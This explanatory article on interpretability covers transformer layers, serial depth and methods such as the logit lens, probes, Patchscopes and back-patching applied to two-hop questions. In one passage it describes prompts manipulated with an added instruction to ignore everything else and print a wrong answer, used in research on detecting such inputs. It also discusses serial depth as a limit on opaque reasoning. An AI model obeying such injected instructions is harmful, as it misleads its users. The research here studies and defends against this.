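# Representations that form too late in a neural network: a cause of capability and safety failures

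## How information moves through a transformer and when it arrives too late

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence, such as a text, by passing it through a stack of layers in a set order. Nearly all current language models are transformers. The layers gradually build up the model's internal description of the text, and different pieces of information form at different layers. The meaning of a word may form in the first few layers, while the person a phrase refers to may become clear only halfway through the stack. Since the layers run in one direction, a model can work out correct information too late to use it, because the layers that needed it have already run. Researchers have offered this explanation for failures as different as wrong answers to questions that combine two facts and harmful images that a safety-trained model does not refuse.

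### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words, parts of words or, in models that take images, patches of a picture. Each token occupies one position in the sequence. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of typically thousands of numbers, and then each layer produces an updated vector for every position. The vector at one position after one layer is called a hidden state. A 32-layer model processing a 100-token text computes 3,200 hidden states.

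Each layer has two sublayers. Attention carries information from one position to another. The second sublayer, a small network known as an MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on each position separately. Write $h_i^l$ for the hidden state at position $i$ after layer $l$, and $h_i^0$ for the vector that enters the first layer. Leaving out some rescaling steps, the update is

$$a_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + \mathrm{Attn}^l(h_1^{l-1}, \dots, h_i^{l-1})$$

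$$h_i^l = a_i^l + \mathrm{MLP}^l(a_i^l)$$

Attention consists of several heads that run in parallel. At each position, a head scores that position and every earlier one by how well they match what the head is tuned to pick up. It converts the scores into weights that add up to one, takes a weighted sum of information from those positions, and adds the result to the current position's state. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of AI models, describes a rough division of labour in which attention mostly routes and combines information across positions, while MLPs transform it and often supply stored facts.

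Both lines of the update add to the old state instead of overwriting it, so the state after any layer is the starting vector plus everything the sublayers have added so far. Information added at layer 18 will therefore often still be there at layer 30, unless a layer in between cancels it.

After the last layer, the model converts the final state at a position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. To generate text, it picks one token, appends it to the sequence, and runs the layers again for the new position.

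### What a hidden state can reach

Under the update rule, the state $h_i^l$ is an input only to layer $l+1$, and only at position $i$ and later positions. The outputs at those positions are then inputs to layer $l+2$, and so on. So within one pass, the state at position $i$ after layer $l$ can affect only positions from $i$ on, and only in layers after $l$. *Thinking Outside the Box* (2026) shows the computation as a grid, with positions running left to right and layers bottom to top, in which information flows upward and to the right.

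An early layer in a transformer can use only partly processed representations of earlier tokens. *Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes the restriction by layer, so that position $t$ at layer $l$ can draw on earlier positions only in the form they had below layer $l$. This remains true while a model generates text, even though every earlier position has by then passed through all the layers. The deeper results are already in memory, as Cai, Zhu and colleagues point out in *T2MLR* (2026), but the shallow layers processing the current token have no connection to them. The restriction makes training faster because a computer can process all positions of a text at once if each layer needs only the layer below. According to Wang and colleagues, it has no benefit during generation, where tokens come one at a time anyway.

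In a standard transformer, information from a late layer can return to an early one only through the token the model writes, which enters the first layer at the next position. Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026) calculate in *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* that a choice among 100,000 possible tokens carries at most about 17 bits, whereas the state behind that choice consists of thousands of numbers. Some experimental architectures add a wider return path.

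### The limit on depth

Each step that needs the result of the previous one takes another layer, so a single pass cannot run more of these steps in sequence than the model has layers. This limit is the same for ten positions as for a hundred thousand, because extra positions only let the model do more work in parallel.

"Layer" is an informal unit, since one could argue over whether a rescaling step counts as one. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) instead counts elementary operations along the longest path through the network. This count depends on sequence length only logarithmically, because adding up $T$ numbers in pairs, then pairs of pairs, takes about $\log_2 T$ rounds. For a text of $T$ tokens, the paper's upper bound for Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, is $11{,}322 + 20\log_2 T$. At the model's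 maximum length this comes to 11,662, about 3 percent more than for a single token.

The number of layers is still a useful measure of depth. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) found that, across open models, a measure of serial depth mostly tracks the number of layers, with a few exceptions. This measure has risen only slowly from one year's models to the next. However, a layer has to be counted each time the model runs it. In a looped transformer, tokens pass through the same block several times, so two passes through 60 layers make 120 steps. This has become more relevant in practice since Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model*, reported that OpenAI uses looping in part of Astra. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the depth of its current models, including Astra, is within a factor of two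 of GPT-4's.

In a small experiment that shows this limit, Tirosh and colleagues trained two-layer transformers to follow a series of reshufflings of five objects and give the final order. A model can combine some reshufflings in parallel, so the number of layers it needs grows only with the logarithm of the series' length. But if a standard conjecture in complexity theory is true, no fixed number of layers is enough for series of every length. Even with eight times the basic training budget, the two-layer model solved series of only up to six reshufflings and did no better than chance on series of twelve or more.

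Models may stay well below this bound. According to *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025), the language models tested did not use more of their depth for harder mathematics problems or for questions that chain together more facts. Deeper models seemed to spread the same kind of computation over more layers. If that holds generally, adding layers may not fix representations that form too late, because the layer at which they form may move later along with the rest of the computation.

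### Three ways to be too late

A state that forms late in the stack is still available to the rest of the text, but only in the layers above it. Wang and colleagues call such a state "depth-frozen". If a feature forms at layer 18 of 32, every later position can read it in layers 19 to 32. Even a state completed at layer 31 can still be read in layer 32.

Whether a representation forms too late depends on where the attention heads that read it are and what the layers above them can do, not on the layer number itself. In a trained model, the heads that carry a given kind of information often do so in a limited range of layers, called the reading window. Training produces this window, and the architecture would also allow a head outside it, such as one in layer 25, to do the same job.

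"Too late" can mean that information forms at a position only after the layers where attention copies from that position to later ones. The later positions then receive an unfinished version.

"Too late" can also mean that the information formed after the layers that hold the knowledge needed next. Suppose a model works out at layer 20 that a phrase describes John Lennon and must then name his spouse, but the MLPs that could supply the name are in layers 5 to 15. The information may well arrive where it should, but the remaining layers cannot use it. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, suggested that transformers can run out of layers in this way.

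Information can also form after the relevant words have been written. This kind of lateness comes from the order of positions, whatever the layer. If a model first represents a request as harmful while processing the 30th token of its reply, that representation can influence only the 31st token and those that follow. The model may break off or add a correction, but the first 30 tokens are already written, and forming the representation in a lower layer at the same position would not change them. An earlier layer might well help when the information forms after the layers that would read it, or after the layers that store the knowledge it is needed to retrieve.

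### A worked example

Suppose a 32-layer model is continuing a story, and the last token so far is at position 20. At that position, a feature representing that the speaker in the story is lying forms at layer 18. Later positions attend to position 20 in layers 10 to 16, before the feature has formed.

A read in layer 10 gets the state that layer 9 produced, and a read in layer 16 gets the state that layer 15 produced. None of those seven states contains the feature, which first appears in layer 18. Layers 19 to 32 keep the feature at position 20, but there it can influence only the choice of token 21, which might be "then". Positions 21 onward continue the story as if the speaker were honest, although examining position 20 at layer 25 would reveal the lie. The later positions could infer the lie again from the text, but if they need the same steps, they will also reach it around layer 18.

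Small changes to the numbers would alter the outcome. If the feature had formed at layer 15, the final read would have picked it up. A head that read position 20 in layer 19 would also have picked it up, leaving 13 more layers to use it.

If the model writes "lying" as token 21, the word enters at the bottom of the stack, so position 21 carries the information before layer 1 runs. Later positions that read position 21 in layers 10 to 16 always get the information and have at least 16 layers left to use it. The longest possible chain of steps grows from 32 to 64. However, one word holds much less than the internal state that produced it. If that state also represented whom the speaker was deceiving and why, the model must write more tokens to record this or compute it again. A model makes this tradeoff repeatedly when it writes out its reasoning before it answers, a practice known as chain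 of thought.

### Changing the computation to test for lateness

If a feature forms at layer 18 but the last components that would read it are at layer 16, it may have formed too late. This does not show that the feature would have helped if it had formed earlier. To test that, researchers change the model's computation and observe the output. Studies of late representations commonly use three procedures to do this.

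In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on one prompt, for instance "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", and records the hidden state at a chosen position and layer. The researcher then runs the model on a second prompt, "The Colosseum is in the city of", and replaces the hidden state at the corresponding position and layer with the recorded one. The remaining layers run as usual. If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, the recorded state contained information about the location and the later layers used it. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because the same information may also be present at other positions, or other parts of the model may compensate for the change.

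Biran and colleagues introduced back-patching, which uses a single prompt, and corrected some wrong answers to two-hop questions with it. The researcher runs the prompt once and records the state at one position after a late layer. On a second run, the researcher replaces the state after an earlier layer, at the same position, with the recorded one and lets the model continue. In the story example, one could copy the state after layer 18 to the position after layer 8. The readers in layers 10 to 16 would then receive the information about the lie in time, provided that layer 9 and those above it do not destroy it. But the copied state also passes through layers 9 to 18 a second time, which lengthens the longest chain from 32 steps to 42 and gives the state another chance to draw on knowledge stored in those layers. A success therefore shows that the earlier arrival or the second pass helped,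 but not which. A failure is also ambiguous, because layer 9 never received that kind of state in training.

Attention knockout locates the reading window. The researcher chooses a position that reads, a position it reads from, and a set of layers, then sets the attention score between the two positions to minus infinity in those layers. This makes the attention weight zero, so nothing passes directly from one position to the other. Everything else runs normally. Repeating this for different sets of layers shows where a block changes the output. Biran and colleagues blocked seven layers at a time, because information tends to cross over several layers and blocking only one may have little effect. In the story example, blocking layers 10 to 16 would alter the continuation if what passes there matters to it, while blocking layers 19 to 32 would alter nothing. The method can miss indirect routes.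 If position 21 reads position 20 and position 22 then reads position 21, information from 20 can still reach 22 after the direct link between them is cut.

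## Measuring when a representation forms and when it is read

In the story example, the feature formed at layer 18 and later positions read in layers 10 to 16. In a real model, researchers have to measure both, and the measured formation layer depends heavily on the method they use. An error of a few layers can make a representation that formed in time look late, or a late one look as if it formed in time.

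### Reading middle layers through the output layer

To turn its last hidden state into a prediction, a model rescales the state and multiplies it by a matrix $W_U$, which gives a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A standard function then turns the logits into probabilities. The logit lens, a technique from 2020, applies the same steps to the state after an earlier layer $l$:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_i^l) = \mathrm{Norm}(h_i^l)\,W_U$$

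The result is the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing. If "Paris" becomes the top prediction after layer 20 and remains so in every later layer, a researcher would call layer 20 its formation layer.

The logit lens works well on GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, where the predictions approach the final one fairly steadily from layer to layer. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that it works much less well on several other models. On a sample text, it gave nothing interpretable for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. For BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top prediction in more than half the layers was often the input token. The logit lens is also biased towards some tokens and against others. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, its average output differed from the model's by 4 to 5 bits, compared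 with 0.0068 bits between a small and a large Pythia model. This bias makes some tokens seem to form too early and others too late.

Even an unbiased lens would detect only content that already has the form of a next-token prediction. A feature for "the speaker is lying" need not make "lying" a likely next word when the next word is "then". The lens may therefore show such a feature many layers after it formed, or not at all.

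Belrose and colleagues' alternative, the tuned lens, adds a small trained correction for each layer:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_l(h_i^l) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_l h_i^l + b_l)$$

The matrix $A_l$ allows for layers that encode the same content along different directions, and the vector $b_l$ stands in for what the remaining layers add on average. The model itself stays fixed. Training picks the $A_l$ and $b_l$ that minimise the average divergence between the model's final prediction $p$ and the lens's prediction $q_l$:

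$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q_l) = \sum_v p(v)\,\log\frac{p(v)}{q_l(v)}$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. The target is what the model goes on to predict, right or wrong, so the correction has no incentive to learn facts that the model does not have.

The tuned lens predicted the next token better than the logit lens in all the model families tested, and with much less bias. It also worked on GPT-Neo and BLOOM. To check whether the lens relies on the same features as the model, Belrose and colleagues found the directions in the hidden state that most influenced the lens, then erased them one by one from the model's hidden states. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, directions that mattered more to the lens also tended to matter more to the model's output, with a rank correlation of 0.89.

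However, a lens trained to anticipate the final prediction can date that prediction too early, because the lens's correction may perform some of the computation that later layers have yet to do. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, chose the older logit lens for this reason. They wanted to know how close a state was to one from which the answer could be read directly, rather than what it would become after more processing.

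Belrose and colleagues also used the layer-by-layer predictions to detect anomalous inputs. They gave Pythia 12B multiple-choice questions from nine datasets, with and without an added instruction to ignore everything else and print a particular wrong answer. They recorded the probability of each answer option after each layer and fitted standard outlier detectors to these probabilities from normal prompts only. On five datasets, the detectors separated normal from manipulated prompts almost perfectly. But a simpler baseline, which measures how far a prompt's state at one middle layer is from those of normal prompts, did as well or better on eight of the nine. The experiment shows that manipulated prompts can be detected well before the output, but it gives little reason to track predictions across all layers to do so.

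The lens also showed that formation layers vary between inputs. For each question, Belrose and colleagues counted the layers Pythia 12B needed before its top answer stopped changing. The count tended to be higher for questions the model had learned late in training, with correlations from 0.16 to 0.66 depending on the dataset. An average formation layer can therefore hide unusual inputs for which the same information forms much later.

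### Probes, Patchscopes and patching

A probe can test for properties that do not correspond to any next token. To train one, researchers collect hidden states from one layer, label each one for the property, and train a small classifier to predict the label from the hidden state. They repeat this at every layer, and the formation layer is where the classifier's accuracy rises.

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model from Alibaba, whether a conclusion followed from a list of premises. They trained probes at different layers to tell valid conclusions from ones with a single altered detail. They scored the probes by AUC, the chance that a probe rates a random valid conclusion above a random invalid one, so 0.5 is guessing. The AUC was at most 0.60 through layer 4, rose through the middle layers, and levelled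 off at about 0.95 by layer 16. The layer at which the verdict counts as present therefore depends on the threshold, and could be soon after layer 4 if the AUC only has to pass 0.60 or layer 16 if it has to reach the plateau.

A probe's curve may also track a different property from the one it was trained to detect. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises, so that the model could not check the conclusion, probes still scored 0.82, compared with 0.96 with the premises. They may have picked up on how plausible the conclusion sounded, since negated sentences, for instance, often sound less plausible. When the altered conclusions kept the same words but swapped the roles, the probe scored only 0.59 without the premises, compared with 0.92 with them. The early part of a probe's curve could therefore reflect how plausible a sentence sounds, and the check against the premises may form later.

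Some studies report the layer where a probe works best, which is not the same as the layer where the representation forms. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, found a direction in the hidden states that separates correct from incorrect answers and works best at roughly 56 to 70 percent of a model's depth. They tested layers from about 60 to 90 percent of depth. For the smallest Llama model, the best layer was the shallowest one tested, so the information may already have been present in much earlier layers.

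*Patchscopes* (2024) describes a more open-ended method. A researcher runs a source prompt $S$ through a model $M$ and takes the hidden state at position $i$ after layer $l$. They then insert it at position $i^*$ and layer $l^*$ while a model $M^*$, which may be the same model, processes a target prompt $T$. The target prompt might list a few names with short descriptions and end with a placeholder for the inserted state. If that state represents John Lennon, the model may continue with "English musician". The logit lens is a special case in which the state is inserted at the final layer, and attention knockout also fits the framework. Researchers have used the method to study, for example, the unstated middle answers of two-hop questions.

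The model generates a description of the content, so there is no classifier to train. But a state inserted into an early layer of the target run passes through most of the layers again, and these may finish identifying a person whom the original run had only partly identified. The method then places the representation's formation too early. It can place it too late if the receiving layer cannot use a state from the source layer, or if the prompt targets the wrong aspect of that state.

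Activation patching can show when a representation starts to form by measuring the effect of replacing activations at each layer. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) studied how models reassemble words that are split into pieces, such as "ta" and "ble" for "table". Earlier work with probes had placed this process in the early to middle layers. Busigin and Pinter took pairs of words with the same second piece, such as "po-or" and "err-or", where the model reassembled one word well and the other badly. They copied the attention output at the second piece from the successful run into the failed one. In Llama 2 7B, doing this in the second of 32 layers moved the result 53 percent of the way towards the successful word, more than copying any other single component in any layer.

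The signal that attention wrote pointed only weakly towards the finished word, and the MLPs did much of the assembly. The process therefore starts in the second layer, but the whole word may become readable only later. Either layer is a valid answer to when the representation forms, but whether it forms too late depends on the layer at which it is complete enough for later components to use.

### Right answers that later layers lose

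A model can reach the correct answer in its middle layers and then lose it in later ones, so a wrong final answer doesn't always mean that the model ran out of layers. *Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023) tested language models on classification tasks preceded by up to 40 worked examples. In some prompts, every example had a wrong label, assigned by a consistent rule, such as "sport" for every vegetable. The logit lens, which decodes a prediction from each intermediate layer, showed that accuracy rose similarly with correct and wrong labels until a "critical layer". After that layer, accuracy kept rising with correct labels but fell with wrong ones.

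In GPT-J, a 28-layer model, accuracy with true and false example labels diverged around layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. Stopping after layer 16 instead of running the whole model raised average accuracy with false labels from 37 to 48 percent, while accuracy with true labels fell only from 66 to 64 percent. Removing only the attention heads after layer 16 gave almost the same improvement as removing all the later layers, whereas removing only the MLPs gave almost none. Some of these late heads copied labels from similar earlier examples. Removing five such heads reduced the accuracy gap between true and false labels by an average of 39 percent across 14 datasets. Late heads were less clearly responsible in another model, GPT-NeoX, where removing all of them did not help.

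Halawi and colleagues suggested that the copying happens late because a model does not represent whether an example's label is correct until after the critical layer. They proposed that heads in still later layers then read this information from the earlier examples. If so, the information forms halfway through the network, early enough for later layers to read it, and the result is harmful. Adding layers after the critical one would not have helped, since using fewer of them improved the result.

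The tuned lens paper found the same decline in BLOOM and two GPT-Neo models, for which the logit lens does not work. Curth and colleagues later found another example in Microsoft's Phi-4-Reasoning, which they tested on questions that chain ten family relations. The logit lens gave the right answer up to 50 percent of the time in the middle layers, but only 10 percent at the end, where the top token was often a row of underscores. They suspect that the cause was partly the prompt, which lacked the chat format the model was trained on. This fault is different from copying false labels, but the right answer did not form too late in either case.

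### Whether probes reveal knowledge that the output lacks

Several studies have found that a probe can separate right answers from wrong ones more accurately than the model's own responses do, and have inferred that models have knowledge they do not express. The information may in fact have reached the output, but if it did not, late formation would be one natural explanation.

In an experiment by Villuri and colleagues, Qwen3-0.6B answered "yes" to all 1,200 questions about whether a conclusion was valid. Half the conclusions were invalid, so it scored exactly 50 percent, although a probe at layer 18 separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.96. The model's final logit for "yes" minus its logit for "no" tended to be larger for valid conclusions, with an AUC of 0.89, but the difference was always positive, so the model always wrote "yes". Moving the cutoff from zero by one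 fixed amount, chosen on other logical structures, raised accuracy to 81 percent. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had about the same effect, mostly by shifting the logits relative to the cutoff.

| Qwen3 model | Probe on hidden states (AUC) | Final "yes" minus "no" logit (AUC) | Written answers correct | Correct with adjusted cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.964 | 0.887 | 50.0% | 81.0% |
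| 4B | 0.989 | 0.979 | 93.2% | 92.7% |
| 8B | 0.989 | 0.980 | 84.8% | 94.2% |

The largest model's written answers were worse than the mid-sized model's mainly because 113 of them contained neither "yes" nor "no". In both the smallest and the largest model, the verdict formed in the middle layers and most of it reached the final logits, so late formation was not the main problem. A small gap remains, though. A probe gave the right verdict on 63 percent of the 82 questions that the 4B model got wrong.

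Other recent comparisons also find small gains once the baseline is strong. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) added hidden states to signals available from the output. This raised the AUC for spotting errors on multiple-choice questions by 0.03 and 0.06 for the two models tested, and by less than 0.005 on a task where the baseline was already near its ceiling. All these gains were statistically distinguishable from zero. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports gains of about 3 percentage points or less for predicting correctness, which are within measurement noise.

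The same paper argues that a model has to represent its own decision to refuse, because its hidden states produce that decision, but need not represent whether its answer is correct. This matters for safety because it means a probe for refusal has a definite representation to detect. The argument does not extend to whether a request is harmful, because harmfulness, like correctness, is not something the model decides.

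Two studies provide evidence on the other side. Armstrong and colleagues used fifty labelled questions to find their correctness direction, then picked the answer whose hidden state lay furthest along it. Across five models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, this beat picking the answer with the highest probability by up to 32 percentage points on factual questions, and by 38 to 52 points on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) found that linear models trained on hidden states with a few dozen labelled examples often estimated economic statistics better than the language model's written answers did, especially for less common statistics.

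These gains are large, but the baselines were fairly weak. Armstrong and colleagues gave their method fifty labelled examples and their baseline none. The economic study compared hidden states with the model's text, not with the probabilities behind it. Villuri and colleagues found that when models wrote out their conclusions, ten surface features of the text, such as length and completeness, could predict correctness as well as a probe or better. It therefore makes sense to check whether the final logits already favour the right answer, and whether the wording alone predicts the error, before attributing that error to late formation.

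### When later positions read earlier ones

A formation layer means little for lateness without a reading window to compare it with. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* gives the broadest measurement bearing on this window. Its researchers ran Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, on school mathematics problems. They then ran the same problems again but skipped one layer at every position up to a chosen point in the text. At later positions, where no layer was skipped, they measured how much each subsequent layer's contribution changed:

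$$\frac{\lVert (h_i^l - h_i^{l-1}) - (\bar h_i^l - \bar h_i^{l-1}) \rVert}{\lVert h_i^l - h_i^{l-1} \rVert}$$

Here $\bar h$ is the state in the run that skips the layer. A value of zero means that later positions did not depend on what that layer added.

Skipping a layer in the first half of the network clearly affected later positions, while skipping one in the second half hardly did, except for a few layers at the very top. Yet the second-half layers mattered as much as the early ones for predicting the next token. They seem mainly to refine the current prediction, and the logit lens showed predictions starting to converge on the final one at about the halfway point.

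This shows which layers write information that later positions use, but not which layers read it. A head in layer 60 could read something written in layer 20. To see when reading ends, the researchers replaced the state at one position, after one layer, with an uninformative average. In an arithmetic example on the 32-layer Llama 3.1 8B, the replacement changed the answer until about the middle of the model and made little difference after that.

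As a rule of thumb, later positions may not read information that forms in the second half of a model. The evidence comes mostly from ten mathematics problems, so heads that act only on rare content, such as a harmful request, might not show up, even though the researchers recorded the largest effect they found and not the average. *From Words to Amino Acids* (Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues, 2026) used a similar test and found the same general pattern in seven families of models trained on proteins. The exception was ESM3, where skipping layers in the first half had relatively small effects.

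Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, looked for the smallest reading window that still lets a model do arithmetic such as 42 + 20 − 15 without writing out any steps. They first replaced each token's state in the early layers with its average over many problems that had the same token in the same place but different numbers elsewhere. The average contains the information that the problem is a three-number sum, but not what the other numbers are. Blocking attention between tokens in those layers had ruined performance, probably because it gave later layers states unlike any that occurred in training.

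On sums of three numbers, Llama 3 8B could wait through about 15 of its 32 layers with almost no loss of accuracy, but its accuracy collapsed if it had to wait one layer more. After the wait, only the last position needed to read the others, and two layers of reading were enough. Under all these restrictions, the model still solved 99.5 percent of the sums it could normally solve. This leaves about 15 layers in which the last position works out the answer alone. If another position finished processing a number only at layer 20, the last position would already have stopped reading by then.

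Although two layers are enough, the unrestricted model may also read through earlier routes that it can do without. The result also varies across tasks. Under the same restrictions, Llama 3.1 8B solved only half of the multiplications it could normally do, and Llama 3 8B solved less than a third of the problems of the form A − B + C.

Curth and colleagues tracked the movement of information on stories about family relations. In one, Michael's son John has a sister, Elizabeth, and the model has to work out that she is Michael's daughter. The researchers changed one relation in a story, for instance from "brother" to "father", so that the correct answer changed too. They then restored the original hidden state at one position after one layer and measured how far the model returned to its original answer:

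$$\mathrm{Recovery} = \max\left(0,\; \frac{d_{\text{patched}} - d_{\text{changed}}}{d_{\text{original}} - d_{\text{changed}}}\right)$$

where $d$ is the logit of the original answer minus the logit of the new one. Restoring the state at the changed word brings back the old answer only until the information has moved on. Restoring it at the last position works only once the information has arrived there. The layers in which neither works well are the ones in which the information is on its way.

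In longer stories, information generally left the changed word in earlier layers. In some of the larger models, the right answer also became readable several layers earlier for easier questions than for harder ones. These results partly contradict the earlier finding that how a model uses its depth does not depend on difficulty. Curth and colleagues note that the earlier study averaged its measurements over all the tokens of an answer, whereas they examined a single token. They call their evidence for pretrained models limited, and the patching results rest on at most 30 stories per setting.

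When Curth and colleagues retrained all the weights of GPT-2 and Pythia models on the stories, information moved between positions over a much larger share of the layers, but the models lost their general ability to produce language. Lighter training that adjusted only the attention parts kept that ability and left the window of layers about the same. A window measured in one model may therefore not hold for a heavily retrained version of it.

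The formation layer and the reading window must also be measured at the same position. In Curth and colleagues' experiments, family relations became readable about two-thirds of the way up the network, after the layers where other studies saw most of the movement of information between positions. But Curth and colleagues measured this at the last position of the prompt, where the model needs the answer only in time to produce the next word.

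## Two-hop questions whose first answer arrives late

A two-hop question depends on two facts but leaves the answer to the first step unstated. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model has to connect the song to John Lennon, the bridge entity, and then Lennon to Yoko Ono. Language models often get such questions wrong even when they complete each step correctly on its own, as in "The performer of Imagine is" and "The spouse of John Lennon is". Since they can recall both facts, the error must come from how they combine them.

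Biran and colleagues attribute such failures to timing. A model may identify Lennon only after it has run the layers that could name his spouse. Later studies have proposed other explanations, including that the model recalls the answer too weakly and that the bridge entity competes with the answer.

### Selecting questions the model should be able to answer

Biran and colleagues built 82,020 two-hop questions from Wikidata, a free database of facts. A model can get some of these right without combining two facts. It might guess a famous name or associate "Imagine" with Yoko Ono directly because the two often appear together in text. To catch these shortcuts, the researchers also gave each model two shortened versions, "The spouse of the performer is" and "The spouse of Imagine is". If the model answered "Yoko Ono" to either, they dropped the question for that model. Between 70,000 and 74,000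 questions per model remained.

The study tested six models: Llama 2 7B and 13B, Llama 3 8B and 70B, and Pythia 6.9B and 12B. For each model, it sampled 202 to 595 questions where the model answered both component questions correctly but not the combined one. It compared these failures with 172 to 656 questions where the model answered both the combined question and the first component question correctly.

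The successes and failures are different questions, which weakens the comparison. The researchers sampled across types of bridge entity to balance the groups, but when a question is about an obscure song, the bridge entity might still form later and the answer might be harder to find. Late formation could then accompany failure without causing it.

### From the song to the spouse

The two most important positions in the prompt are the last token of "Imagine", where the model has just processed the subject of the question, and the final token, "is", where it has to produce the answer.

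Biran and colleagues used Patchscopes to look for the bridge entity, such as Lennon, in the hidden states at the subject. They inserted the hidden state from each layer into every layer of the target run in turn and sampled three continuations each time. If any continuation named the bridge entity, they counted it as present in that state. They found it in 41 to 78 percent of questions, depending on the model and on whether the model answered correctly. When Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, answered correctly, the bridge entity first appeared at layer 8.9 on average. The logit lens would have missed many of these early appearances because the name was not yet among the top tokens.

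The information then has to reach the final token. The researchers looked for this transfer in several ways, including blocking attention from the final token to the subject and checking whether the bridge entity became readable at the final token. At least one method detected a transfer in 71 to 97 percent of cases, mostly in the middle layers.

Yoko Ono becomes readable at the final token about midway through the network or somewhat earlier. Patchscopes found the right answer there in 71 to 86 percent of the successes. Higher layers then make the name the most likely next word, and in most of the models MLPs contribute more than attention. In Llama 2 13B, for example, an MLP's update had the predicted word as its top token in 69 percent of the successes, compared with 29 percent for attention.

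In three of the six models, when the model answered correctly, the bridge entity became readable at the final token later, on average, than the answer did. In Llama 3 70B, the bridge entity appeared there at layer 35.2 and the answer at layer 30.7. This does not fit a simple account in which the model first finds the bridge entity and then uses it at the final token to find the answer. The two averages cover partly different questions, so they do not prove that the order was reversed in any one case. But the model may not always look up the spouse at the final token. It has already read "The spouse of the performer of" by the time it reaches "Imagine", so it could begin both steps there.

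### Failures are not always later

If late formation causes the failures, the bridge entity should generally form at a later layer when the model fails than when it succeeds. The table gives the average layer at which each stage first appeared, with successes before the slash and failures after it.

| Model (number of layers) | Bridge entity at the subject | Transfer to the final token | Answer at the final token |
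|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (32) | 8.9 / 9.1 | 12.8 / 8.1 | 16.2 / 17.5 |
| Llama 2 13B (40) | 7.7 / 7.4 | 15.5 / 17.0 | 16.9 / 16.9 |
| Llama 3 8B (32) | 8.9 / 11.9 | 10.2 / 7.5 | 13.5 / 17.2 |
| Llama 3 70B (80) | 27.1 / 29.2 | 29.1 / 20.1 | 30.7 / 35.9 |
| Pythia 6.9B (32) | 5.4 / 4.9 | 11.9 / 8.1 | 14.1 / 13.6 |
| Pythia 12B (36) | 5.0 / 6.3 | 11.2 / 9.3 | 13.5 / 17.2 |

Llama 3 8B fits the explanation best. In its failures, the bridge entity forms three layers later than in its correct answers, and the transfer begins almost three layers earlier. On average, the final token therefore starts to read the subject before the bridge entity has formed there. The average order reverses in the same way in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 70B, although in the 7B model the bridge entity forms only 0.2 layers later.

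The other three models fit this explanation less well. In Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B, the bridge entity forms slightly earlier in the failures than in the successes. In Pythia 12B, it forms 1.3 layers later in the failures, but still about three layers before the transfer. The averages for these models are therefore not evidence that the bridge entity formed too late to be used.

The early transfers in the failures may also be partly an artefact of the test. When a model had answered correctly, blocking attention counted as evidence of a transfer only if it made the answer wrong, whereas any change in the generated text counted when the model had answered incorrectly. The second criterion is easier to meet, so it will tend to be met in earlier layers.

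The averages also leave out every question for which Patchscopes never found the entity, about half of the questions in the smaller Llama models. If Lennon never became readable, the failure might have nothing to do with timing. In 33 to 65 percent of the failures, Patchscopes found the correct final answer at the final token. Some of these models may have computed the answer and then lost it, as happens with misleading examples in a prompt. Or the inserted state may have held only Lennon and a request for his spouse, and the model then retrieved Ono during the Patchscopes run.

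### What back-patching repaired

The layer averages can show only that lateness and failure are correlated in some models. Biran and colleagues therefore tried back-patching on the failed questions, separately at the subject and at the final token.

Back-patching at the subject repaired from 32 percent of failures (in Llama 2 13B) to 66 percent (in Pythia 6.9B). At the final token, the range was 36 to 62 percent. But a failure counted as repaired if *any* combination of source and target layer gave the right answer. A 32-layer model has 496 combinations with the target below the source, and an 80-layer model has 3,160. To use the method on a new question, one would have to pick a working combination without knowing the answer. Biran and colleagues say that back-patching is not practical in its current form, and that letting a model write out its reasoning would be far more effective.

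With this many attempts, chance could also produce successes. Suppose that each of $n$ attempts disturbs the model in some arbitrary way and has a small probability $p$ of producing the right answer. If the attempts were independent, the probability of at least one success would be

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

For $p = 0.001$ and $n = 496$, this is 39 percent, almost exactly the rate for the subject position in Llama 3 8B. The comparison exaggerates the role of chance, because the attempts are far from independent: neighbouring layers hold similar states and often give the same output. But it still shows why a control is necessary. Biran and colleagues report no control that uses random vectors or states from unrelated questions, although later work on ambiguous words includes stronger controls.

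Nor does it help that back-patching "kept" every correct answer correct. The same rule applied there, so one harmless combination among hundreds was enough.

The layers at which back-patching worked are better evidence. In Llama 2 13B, copying at the subject worked best from lower layers, around those where the bridge entity forms, and never worked when the target layer was high. Copying at the final token worked best from upper layers into low ones. This difference in source layers is harder to attribute to arbitrary disturbance than the advantage of low target layers, where any disturbance might do more because more of the network is still to run.

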